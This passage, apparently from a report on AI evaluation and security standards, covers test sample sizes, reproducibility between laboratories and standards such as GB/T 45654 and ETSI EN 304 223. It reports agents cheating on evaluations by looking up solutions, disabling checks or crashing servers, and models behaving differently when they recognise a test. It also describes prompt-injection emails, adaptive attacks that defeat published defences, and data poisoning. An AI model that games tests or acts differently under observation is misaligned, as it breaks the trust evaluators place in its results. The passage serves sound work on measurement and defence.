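| 2% | 149 | 2,980 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 599,120 |

Setting limits for separate groups requires much more testing. If one critical patient in ten is over 80, a hospital needs almost 60,000 arrivals to find 299 critical patients in that age group. At 100 arrivals a day, that takes more than a year and a half.

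A test that allows no misses needs the fewest patients to support the claim, but good models often fail it. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of rating 299 patients without a miss. A larger test can allow some misses at the same 95% confidence, such as one among 473 patients or five among 1,049. The 1,049-patient test raises that model's chance of passing to 57%. The standard should make the supplier choose the test size beforehand, because a supplier that keeps adding patients until the result looks good has more than a 5% chance of passing a bad model.

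The 95% means that a model at the limit would fail the test at least 19 times in 20. It is easily misread as the chance that a model that passes is safe. A lower confidence level requires far fewer patients. At 50%, 69 are enough for a 1% limit. A clause that gives a threshold without a confidence level therefore lets the supplier decide how much testing to do.

### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the chance of another. Real cases come in clusters. Patients in one hospital, for example, share the same equipment, nurses and way of writing notes. A common approximation divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients from each hospital and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. Suppose a test uses 300 critical patients, 30 from each of ten hospitals, and ρ is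 0.1. The divisor is 3.9, so the 300 patients count as only about 77 independent ones. If the model misses none of them, the tester can claim a miss rate below 3.8%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent patients would support.

This mistake is easy to make in robustness tests. A supplier can take 30 patient records, alter each in ten ways and report 300 tests without a miss, even though the model was tested on only 30 patients.

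An unrepresentative sample is worse, because no formula corrects it. A hospital might look for critical patients only among those a doctor saw within ten minutes. If the hospital already uses the model to decide who sees a doctor, most of the patients the model missed won't be in that group. They went home, or died before anyone established how ill they were. The test would find almost no misses, and a larger sample would only make the tester more certain of the wrong figure. To avoid this, the tester has to follow up a random sample of all arrivals, including those the model rated non-urgent.

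The method is unworkable for very rare failures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the actual death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

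The figure of 275 million miles depends on choices that a standard would have to spell out. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the figure to about 64 million miles. They also included motorcyclists' deaths in the fatality rate for human drivers. Leaving those deaths out would lower that rate and so raise the required distance.

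By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the distance that had seemed out of reach when Kalra and Paddock calculated it. The cars had about three crashes with a death or serious injury, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people. But Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, so this figure can't be used to answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. The cars also drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and the human benchmark excludes freeways.

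More importantly for a standard, Waymo collected these miles while carrying passengers. It describes the data as retrospective and relies on a safety case to decide whether the cars are ready for the road. An acceptance test has to come before release and apply to the version the supplier is about to sell.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objected that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except the miles it has driven without an accident, although nobody would develop one without many precautions. It is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already have in the car's safety. This can reduce the testing needed, but the researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the conclusion depends heavily on the initial confidence. A standard that accepts this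 reasoning has to require the supplier to justify that confidence, and the natural place to do so is an assurance case.

### China's numbers for generative AI

Few AI standards contain numbers that a tester can check in this way. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025, GB/T 45654-2025) is an exception. It sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services offered to the public and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but providers have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion.

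The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight, including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, concern content that violates "socialist core values". Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

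The standard's main clauses set two thresholds. A provider must not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of a random sample of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The "qualified rate", which is the share of the model's generated content that is free of all 31 risks, must be at least 90%.

The rest of the method is in an appendix marked "for reference":

| Test | Question bank | Sample | Expected result |
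|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | At least 1,000 questions for human reviewers and at least 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers free of the risks, by both methods |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, covering 17 of the risks | At least 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health | At least 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

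The assessor should update all three banks at least once a month, which makes it harder for suppliers to tune a model to known questions. It also makes sense to test both whether a model refuses requests it should refuse and whether it answers those it should answer. A model that refused everything would produce no harmful content, but it would fail the third test. The method is specific enough for an outsider to repeat and dispute, unlike a requirement for "an appropriate level of robustness".

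However, the clauses require the 90% rate, while the appendix gives the sample of 1,000 only as a reference method. This is a weakness because a provider could test just 20 answers, find 18 acceptable, and measure a rate of 90%. A service that produces harmful content in answer to one question in five would score at least 90% on a test that small about 20% of the time.

Even with the full sample, a service can pass when its true failure rate is above 10%, because the standard compares the measured rate with 90% and makes no allowance for chance. A service that gives 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions passes, but its true failure rate could be as high as 11.7% at 95% confidence. A service with a true failure rate of 11% would pass about one time in six. A provider could show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% only if its service gave no more than about 84 bad answers. Similarly,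 a model that answers 15 of 300 questions it should refuse passes with a refusal rate of exactly 95%, though its true failure rate could be as high as 7.6%.

The single average is a bigger problem, because it can hide complete failure on several risks. The appendix requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 each on terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 on each. A model that failed all of these would give about 75 bad answers and still pass comfortably if it did well on everything else. Even safe answers to all 25 questions on terrorism would show only that a model fails on fewer than 11% of such questions.

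The pass rate doesn't measure how often users see harmful content either. The assessor writes questions to cover the risks, whereas most users ask about things like recipes and homework. If a service receives ten million questions a day and one in 1,000 resembles those in the bank, a 10% failure rate on those means 1,000 harmful answers a day. If only one in 100,000 does, it means ten. A provider could estimate the real share from its logs, but the threshold doesn't include that estimate. The threshold also doesn't cover people who keep rephrasing a question until they get a harmful answer, because they are looking for the failures that a random sample may miss.

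The clause gives no reason for choosing 90%. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so the committee at least had good information about what existing models could achieve. To account for the severity of the harm as well, it could keep the overall 90% and add separate limits for the most serious risks. To show a failure rate below 1% for each of the eight risks in the first group, an assessor would need 299 questions on each with no bad answers, or 2,392 in all. That is not many more than the 2,000 questions the bank must already contain.

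## Specifying tests that independent laboratories can repeat

A supplier whose product fails at one laboratory can take it to another. If the second laboratory passes the same product, the certificate a buyer sees reflects the choice of laboratory more than the product. A standard therefore has to describe its test in enough detail for independent laboratories to reach the same verdict.

Two laboratories that pull apart samples of the same steel get nearly the same breaking strength. Laboratories that test AI can disagree for several reasons:

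- Outputs are partly random. A language model usually draws each word from a range of likely ones. Testers can set its "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero, but some variation remains. One reason is that the company running the model processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch affects tiny rounding errors that can tip a close choice between two words.
- The model can change without notice. A supplier may update a model and keep its name. Cloud companies may also run the same model with less precise numbers to save money, so laboratories that rent it from different companies may get different results.
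- Each laboratory may have its own test harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and scoring rules through which it tests a system.
- Another AI model often does the grading, and two such graders may judge the same answer differently.

Most of these warnings appear in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first joint guidance from a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union.

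### How far apart two results may be

ISO 5725, a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, defines repeatability as the agreement between results when the same operator in the same laboratory uses the same method and equipment on identical items within a short time. It defines reproducibility as the agreement between results when different laboratories, with their own operators and equipment, use the same method on identical items.

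The standard expresses each as a limit that the difference between two results should exceed no more than one time in twenty. If s is the standard deviation of results within a laboratory and L is the standard deviation between laboratories, then:

repeatability limit = 2.8 × s

reproducibility limit = 2.8 × √(L² + s²)

The 2.8 is 1.96 × √2, rounded. In a normal distribution, 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, and the √2 is there because both results vary.

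Suppose a test scores the office agent from 0 to 100, with a spread of 1 point within a laboratory and 3 points between laboratories. The reproducibility limit is 2.8 × √10, or about 8.9 points. If the pass mark is 90, one laboratory could give the agent 92 and another 84 without either making a mistake. Nor could a buyer conclude that an agent with 92 from one laboratory is safer than a different agent with 84 from the other.

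This helps suppliers of inadequate products. An agent that would average 88 across all laboratories has a 26% chance of reaching 90 at any one of them. If its supplier tries three, there is a 60% chance that at least one will pass it.

Averaging 100 runs in each laboratory almost removes the 1-point spread between runs but leaves the 3-point spread between laboratories, so the limit falls only to 8.4. If the laboratories instead agree on the details of the test and reduce the spread between them to half a point, the limit falls to 3.1, even with a single run each.

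The committee also has to decide whether the remaining uncertainty counts for or against the agent. If it counts against the agent, one laboratory would have to measure at least 95.2 with the original spread, or 91.8 with the smaller one, to show with 95% confidence that the agent's average across laboratories is above 90. To find out the spread, the committee has to ask several laboratories to test the same system before it sets the pass mark. Trials under ISO 5725 commonly use 8 to 15 laboratories.

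### What the joint testing exercises found

Government institutes have run smaller trials. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they measured accuracies of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9%, although all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step.

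The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write before cutting it off. After they corrected this, Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. Three laboratories are too few for a proper estimate of the reproducibility limit, but the original results imply about 9.5 points and the corrected ones about 2.4, so most of the disagreement had come from the software around the model.

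The results of a second test, of reading comprehension, were harder to reconcile because no team had made a mistake. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100. The American team had it reason step by step, spent time improving the instructions, and got 82.7. A standard has to specify how much of this work a laboratory may do. For a product such as the triage model, the laboratory should use the instructions that the supplier ships. In a test of whether a model could help a criminal, basic instructions may understate the danger.

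NAAIMES would let laboratories adapt instructions to a model when testing what it can do, but would keep the scoring the same for every model. It also tells them to improve the instructions on one set of questions and report results from another, because otherwise they may find wording that works only on the test questions.

The network's second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third turned to agents, which take many steps and use tools, so more can go wrong in the test itself. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 79 hacking tasks that two models attempted ten times each. One model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the tasks, and the other did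 so on 49%. A laboratory that ran one of these tasks only once could have recorded either outcome. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Some of the failures came from the test environment. The instructions for one exercise gave the name of a file the agent was meant to read as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this error caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, though a more capable model might have worked around them.

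An average score can also hide how repeatable an agent's behaviour is. Consider two invented agents that each complete 70% of 100 tasks on average. One always fails the same 30 tasks, so it scores 70 every time. The other has a 30% chance of failing each task, so its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. An employer can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do that with the second. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for this reason that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability had improved only slightly. Agents often coped with a broken connection but failed when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

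### How much the harness and the grader matter

The largest differences come from the harness. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. On the same day, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

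Both figures are correct. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation treats its result as the like-for-like figure. A buyer whose product will include OpenAI's features may learn more from the other figure. But a clause that required "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying the harness would let the supplier determine whether the model passes by choosing which one to use.

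Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust. If a standard doesn't specify how to score cheating, laboratories could therefore get results that differ more than twentyfold from the same attempts.

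Automated graders are another source of disagreement. In the exercise on agents, two AI models judged whether agents had acted safely in tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Seah and colleagues found that one judge disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. Some passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, whereas the annotators failed it because it had already partly complied. But the annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

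In a hypothetical example, two laboratories grade the same runs of an agent that acts safely in 80% of them. The first laboratory's grader passes 30% of the unsafe runs and fails 5% of the safe ones, so the laboratory reports that 82% of the runs were safe. The second laboratory's grader passes 10% of the unsafe runs and fails 10% of the safe ones, so that laboratory reports 74%.

A laboratory can correct for this if it knows its grader's errors. If a is the share of unsafe runs that the grader passes and b is the share of safe runs that it fails, then:

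true share of safe runs = (reported share − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the first laboratory this gives (0.82 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 80%, and the second gets the same answer. To estimate a and b, people have to grade a representative sample of runs, as NAAIMES recommends whenever a model does the grading. The sample must resemble the runs in the test, since a model that grades well in English may grade badly in Telugu.

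### Whether the test measures the right thing

Two laboratories can get the same result and both be wrong if the test doesn't measure what its name suggests. Researchers call the match between a test and the concept it is meant to measure "construct validity". A test of whether the triage model answers medical exam questions might be reproducible but reveal little about whether the model detects sepsis from a nurse's hurried notes.

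SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, shows how a respected test can lose its validity. A model solves a problem if its repair passes automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and a report by The Decoder, at least 59.4% of these problems had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

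Each defect makes the other worse. A model that has memorized the published repair can pass a faulty check, while a model that works out a different but correct repair fails it. The benchmark may then rank the first model above the second, and every laboratory that repeats the test will get the same ranking.

A model can also find test answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test records at NIST's centre for AI standards and found agents that had looked up solutions online, installed newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair, or switched off the checks. In most benchmarks they examined, agents succeeded by cheating in well under 1% of the records. In an internal hacking benchmark, the figure was at least 4.8%, because agents crashed the server with a crude attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Hamin and Edelman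 recommend reviewing records for cheating, closing loopholes in the tasks, and agreeing for each benchmark on what an agent may do.

Secret test questions reduce contamination but make it harder for anyone else to repeat the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme, launched by NIST, that evaluates models on data their developers have never seen. ExecutiveGov lists the programme's first three tasks, all in image analysis, which come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. If only one laboratory holds the data, nobody else can check its results. A standards committee could instead publish the rules for writing questions, have each laboratory keep its own secret set, and give all the laboratories a smaller secret set in common. If two laboratories get different results on the common questions, the choice of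 questions cannot be the cause.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that created a false identity and used it to submit an application, but called the task an exercise and recommended using such simulations responsibly. This makes it hard to know whether the agent would have refused a real request. NAAIMES adds that a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them, and that measuring this is still a research problem.

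Car regulators faced a deliberate version of this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and fully reduce their emissions only during those tests. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases on the road. A laboratory could similarly run the office agent's tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as a company called "Example Ltd", and compare the results with records from ordinary use. A large difference, whatever its cause, would mean that the test score can't support a safety claim.

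### Guidance from NIST, ISO and IEC

Evaluators have more guidance on these problems than they had two years ago, but most of it is voluntary and still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026 that covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The network based its own guidance on this draft and added detail for outside evaluators. Neither document specifies how closely two laboratories' results must agree.

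Another NIST report, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind, which evaluators often confuse. Suppose a model always answers 180 of 200 questions correctly. Its benchmark score is 90% every time a laboratory repeats the test. But if the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger field, its estimated score for the whole field has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and repeating the same questions doesn't reduce it. NIST used a statistical model to separate variation between repeated tests from variation between questions in the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. A safety standard should usually use the estimate for the whole field, because a medical model, for example, will be used on patients whose symptoms weren't in the test set.

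In August 2026 NIST also published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which describes a four-stage method for turning an organisation's objectives into a tailored set of tests. The method suits a hospital that wants to know whether a triage model works on its own wards. It is less useful for certification, because two organisations that follow it properly can end up with different tests.

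The international committees have begun to fill the gap. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers how to measure and compare the performance of classifiers, such as a model that sorts patients by urgency. The ISO/IEC 42119 series extends existing standards for software testing to AI. NIST is also preparing to propose a framework for designing tests, and intends it to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing.

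Agent tests have the least guidance, although they need it most. The network's first document did not cover agents, safeguard tests, or tests of how a model tends to behave. After the network met in Seoul in 2026, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that agents would get particular attention next.

### What a test clause must fix

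A committee can't require identical outputs from systems that are partly random. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as how stable the measured properties remain when conditions are varied in a controlled way. The laboratory first fixes the software versions and the seeds (the numbers that start a random process) and takes a baseline measurement. It then varies conditions that also vary in real use, such as the wording of a request or the hardware, and measures how much the result changes. The standard sets how much change is acceptable.

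Under this definition, the office agent can word an email differently every time, as long as the share of emails it sends to the wrong person stays within the limit. Bisconti and Galisai also propose that the supplier declare which components behave randomly and provide a packaged test environment that others can run.

The definition is sensible, but the committee must still choose the properties and the variations. It should base both on the hazard, as with robustness.

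The table shows, with invented details, what a clause would have to specify for one hazard. An employee asks the office agent to send a contract to "Anna", but two people named Anna work at the company. A safe agent asks the employee which one they mean.

| What the clause fixes | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|
| System under test | The complete agent as sold, with its model version, instructions, filters and tools |
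| Changes during the test | The supplier freezes the version; the laboratory repeats 20 tasks at the end to detect any change |
| Harness | A packaged simulation of a company with 50 employees, which every laboratory uses |
| Settings | The temperature and length limits that customers get |
| Tasks | 400 secret tasks written to published rules, of which all laboratories share 50 |
| Variations | Three wordings of each request, with and without signs of a test |
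| Runs | Five for each wording, all of which count |
| Unsafe result | The contract reaches the wrong Anna, even if the agent apologises afterwards |
| Grading | Software checks the simulated mailboxes; people check a random sample of 200 runs |
| Faults and cheating | The laboratory repeats runs in which a tool broke, and counts a success achieved by cheating as a failure |
| Verdict | The agent passes if the upper 95% confidence limit on unsafe results is below 1% |
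| Records | Full logs, software versions, settings, results for each task and all departures from the method |

Counting all five runs prevents a supplier from reporting only the best one. The rule on broken tools needs a limit, because a laboratory could otherwise discard inconvenient failures as technical faults. The laboratory should report how many runs it repeated, and stop testing if there are many.

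Checking the mailboxes avoids much of the trouble with automated graders, because software can determine where the contract went without interpreting the agent's explanation. Committees should look for such observable results wherever they can. But NAAIMES warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. A person still needs to judge, for example, whether an email to the right recipient reveals too much.

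All this detail dates quickly and costs money. A committee can keep the definition of the unsafe result and the rule for the verdict in the main text, and put the harness and tasks in an annex that it can revise separately. It should also publish the reproducibility limit it found in its trial, so that a buyer comparing results of 92 and 84 knows the difference may mean little.

### Which research could replace procedures with limits

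Better measurement would let committees replace some process requirements with limits on what a system does. The most useful research would establish which test results predict harm in use. A standard can require the triage supplier to miss no more than 2% of critical patients because missing one is close to the harm itself. For the office agent, nobody has shown that a low error rate in a simulated company means a low error rate in a real one. Until somebody does, committees have reason to require procedures for supervising the agent and investigating its mistakes.

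Research on coverage, meaning how much of a system's possible behaviour its tests have explored, would help with rare failures. Alur and colleagues note that testers lack adequate measures of it. With such a measure, a rail profile could require that tests of the obstacle detector cover a stated share of its operating conditions. Today the profile has to rely on searching for dangerous situations, as in ISO 21448.

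Graders with known error rates would make it possible to set limits on harms that software can't detect by checking a mailbox, such as bad advice or an unnecessary disclosure. If testers could reliably detect when a model is reacting to a test, even when its output doesn't mention the test, it would be reasonable to rely on laboratory results for agents. If tests were cheaper, suppliers could repeat them after every update, but NAAIMES treats it as an open question whether versions that use less computing power are good enough.

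These advances would make some procedures unnecessary, such as committee meetings to decide whether a model is "sufficiently robust", but the procedures that keep measurements trustworthy would still be necessary.

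## Writing security requirements against attackers who adapt

Suppose a laboratory sends the office agent 1,000 emails with hidden instructions, and the agent ignores them all. If this were a safety test with independent cases, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. That claim holds only if future cases resemble the sample, and a criminal will deliberately write emails that don't. He can buy the same agent and see which messages it ignores.

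This has happened to published defences. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine recent defences for image classifiers and broke six completely and one partly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The developers had mainly used attacks that predated their defences, while Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for those defences.

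A list of test attacks therefore starts to lose value as soon as a committee publishes it, because suppliers train their systems to resist the listed attacks and attackers use others. The list is still worth testing products against, since anyone who can copy an old attack can exploit a product that fails. But passing is weak evidence that a product will resist new attacks.

### Repeated attempts

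An attacker can also keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
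| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker can try many times, and resisting 99% of attacks isn't enough to make an agent secure. To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries below 5%, the agent has to resist about 99.95% of attacks.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. A 1% success rate may mean that every message works once in 100 tries, or that one message in 100 works every time. In the second case, resending a failed message is useless, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it against every company that has the product. A laboratory can distinguish the two cases by sending each message many times and reporting the results for each one separately.

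Attackers also learn from failure. Suppose the success rate starts at 1% and doubles after every ten failed attempts. After 50 attempts the attacker has a 96% chance of having succeeded, compared with 39% if the rate had stayed at 1%. But an operator who notices the first few attempts may block the sender and prevent the rest. A standard that limits the success rate per attempt therefore also needs to limit how many attempts the system allows before someone intervenes.

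### What EN 304 223 requires

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, is the most complete general standard on AI security so far. It began as a technical specification in April 2025 and became a European standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. It covers AI that its makers intend to deploy, including generative AI, and groups 13 principles into five phases of a system's life.

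| Phase | Principles | Example of a mandatory provision |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats<br>2. Design for security as well as function<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility | Staff training includes AI security, fitted to each role |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate | Developers and operators publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities |
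| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Operators explain the system's limitations and likely failures |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches<br>12. Monitor behaviour | Operators log what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Whoever retires a model securely deletes the data and settings |

The standard assigns most duties to developers, to "system operators" who deploy the system, or to "data custodians" who control the data. For the office agent, the supplier is the developer and the employer is usually the operator. An employer that adapts the agent also takes on a developer's duties.

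Several provisions address attacks that ordinary software doesn't face. One is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious material on a public website in the hope that a developer will train a model on it. Since developers will probably discover this only after training, if ever, ETSI requires them to record where they got public data and how they used it. If someone later reports a poisoned site, developers can at least check whether they trained the model on it.

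Most of the provisions are process requirements, and none contains an acceptance threshold. The closest to a performance requirement is provision 5.1.2-2, which requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Assessors cannot apply this provision because it does not specify an attacker. No product on the market would meet a literal reading of it, and ETSI accepts elsewhere in the standard that AI systems still carry a higher level of risk after their makers apply controls.

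Operators must also choose their controls partly by cost and by their "corporate risk tolerance". A hospital may be more or less willing than its patients to tolerate an altered triage rating, so this approach has the same problem as management-system standards, which is deciding whose risk to manage.

### Three provisions applied to the office agent

Provision 5.1.2-6 is probably the most useful one for agents. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs in order to function, and to assess the risk of each. Suppose a supplier sells an agent to book meetings, file documents and prepare payments. An assessor exports the agent's list of permissions and finds that it can also release payments. She removes that permission and runs the advertised tasks again. If they all still work, the agent didn't need the permission and doesn't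 meet the provision.

The check works even if nobody can predict how attackers will deceive the model, because an agent without permission to release money can't release it. But the supplier decides what the product is for, so if it advertises an agent that "pays your invoices", that permission becomes necessary and only the risk assessment remains.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) warns that an agent's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker can coerce them, so that assessment should cover everything the model might do, not only what its designers expect. It suggests listing every connection with its permissions, asking a security specialist what harm the connections could do to the organisation, and examining what happens if the agent uses them in the wrong order. For example, an office agent that reads a confidential file and then sends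 an email could leak the file's contents, even though each action is harmless on its own.

Provision 5.2.2-2 requires developers who offer outside customers an API, a connection through which other software can use the model, to apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the rate of requests. An assessor can open a test account, exceed the limit and see whether the system stops answering. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, cutting an attacker from 100 attempts to ten lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 63% to about 10%. However, ETSI gives no figure for the limit, so a million requests an hour would still count. An attacker who can open ten accounts can also make 100 attempts again, unless the developer detects that the accounts belong to the same person.

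This provision doesn't cover the main danger to the office agent, which comes from attackers who write to an employee and never use the API. A profile for office agents could address this by limiting how many messages from unknown senders the agent may act on in a day.

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test every model and system in a security assessment before release. An assessor can ask for the report, check that it covers the version on sale, and compare the tests with the threat model, which states who may attack and with what access, effort and aim. The guide recommends basing the tests on the threat model and takes many of its examples from attack lists published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. For a chatbot, it proposes adding AI attacks to the annual penetration test, in which specialists try to break in.

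The provision does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. A supplier could test its agent, record ten serious flaws, fix none of them and still comply. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them, so the people who built the filters may also be the ones who judge whether they work.

### Guidance and conformity documents

The guide applies the provisions to a few kinds of organisation, such as a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and a small firm that releases its own. It doesn't cover how to verify conformity, which ETSI assigned to another document, TS 104 216. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described that document as still in development. A buyer relying on a claim of conformity should ask which edition of TS 104 216, if any, the assessor used.

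ETSI has previously supplemented its baseline standard for connected consumer devices with a specification for assessing them, TS 103 701. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security expects the specification to make test results comparable. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that Australian rules based on the baseline standard became mandatory for smart devices in March 2026. But checking whether a doorbell has a default password is much easier than checking whether an AI agent can be deceived.

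The ETSI report TR 104 066 describes methods for testing the security of machine-learning components. According to a catalogue kept by KIOS, a research centre in Cyprus, it doesn't cover testing how a component interacts with the rest of the system. Most of the harm from the office agent would arise from those interactions. ETSI also plans a report, TR 104 159, on applying the standard to generative AI, but IDM lists its subjects as deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, and doesn't mention agents.

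ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents EN 304 223 as positioned to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, but that is not the same as a presumption of conformity. The standard's Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation. A provider can use the standard as evidence but still has to show that it meets the law.

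### Other routes to a security requirement

CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18282, the standard meant to give that presumption. It has to support the part of Article 15 that requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article names data poisoning, manipulated inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. By October 2026, the Commission had cited EN 18286 but not prEN 18282. Even once cited, prEN 18282 would do little for an office agent outside the high-risk categories.

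American agencies already choose their security controls from a large NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. An overlay selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system, much as a profile does with a general standard. Agencies and their auditors know the catalogue, and using overlays means they don't have to build a second system for AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* covers five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

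The project has a new name, but the latest document on its page is still NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline from January that covers only predictive AI. NIST will put the outline's content into two reports, IR 8605 and IR 8605A. The triage supplier therefore knows roughly what to expect, while the office agent's supplier has only a description of the planned use case. For developers, NIST (2025) plans to map the controls to its practices for secure AI development and its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models.

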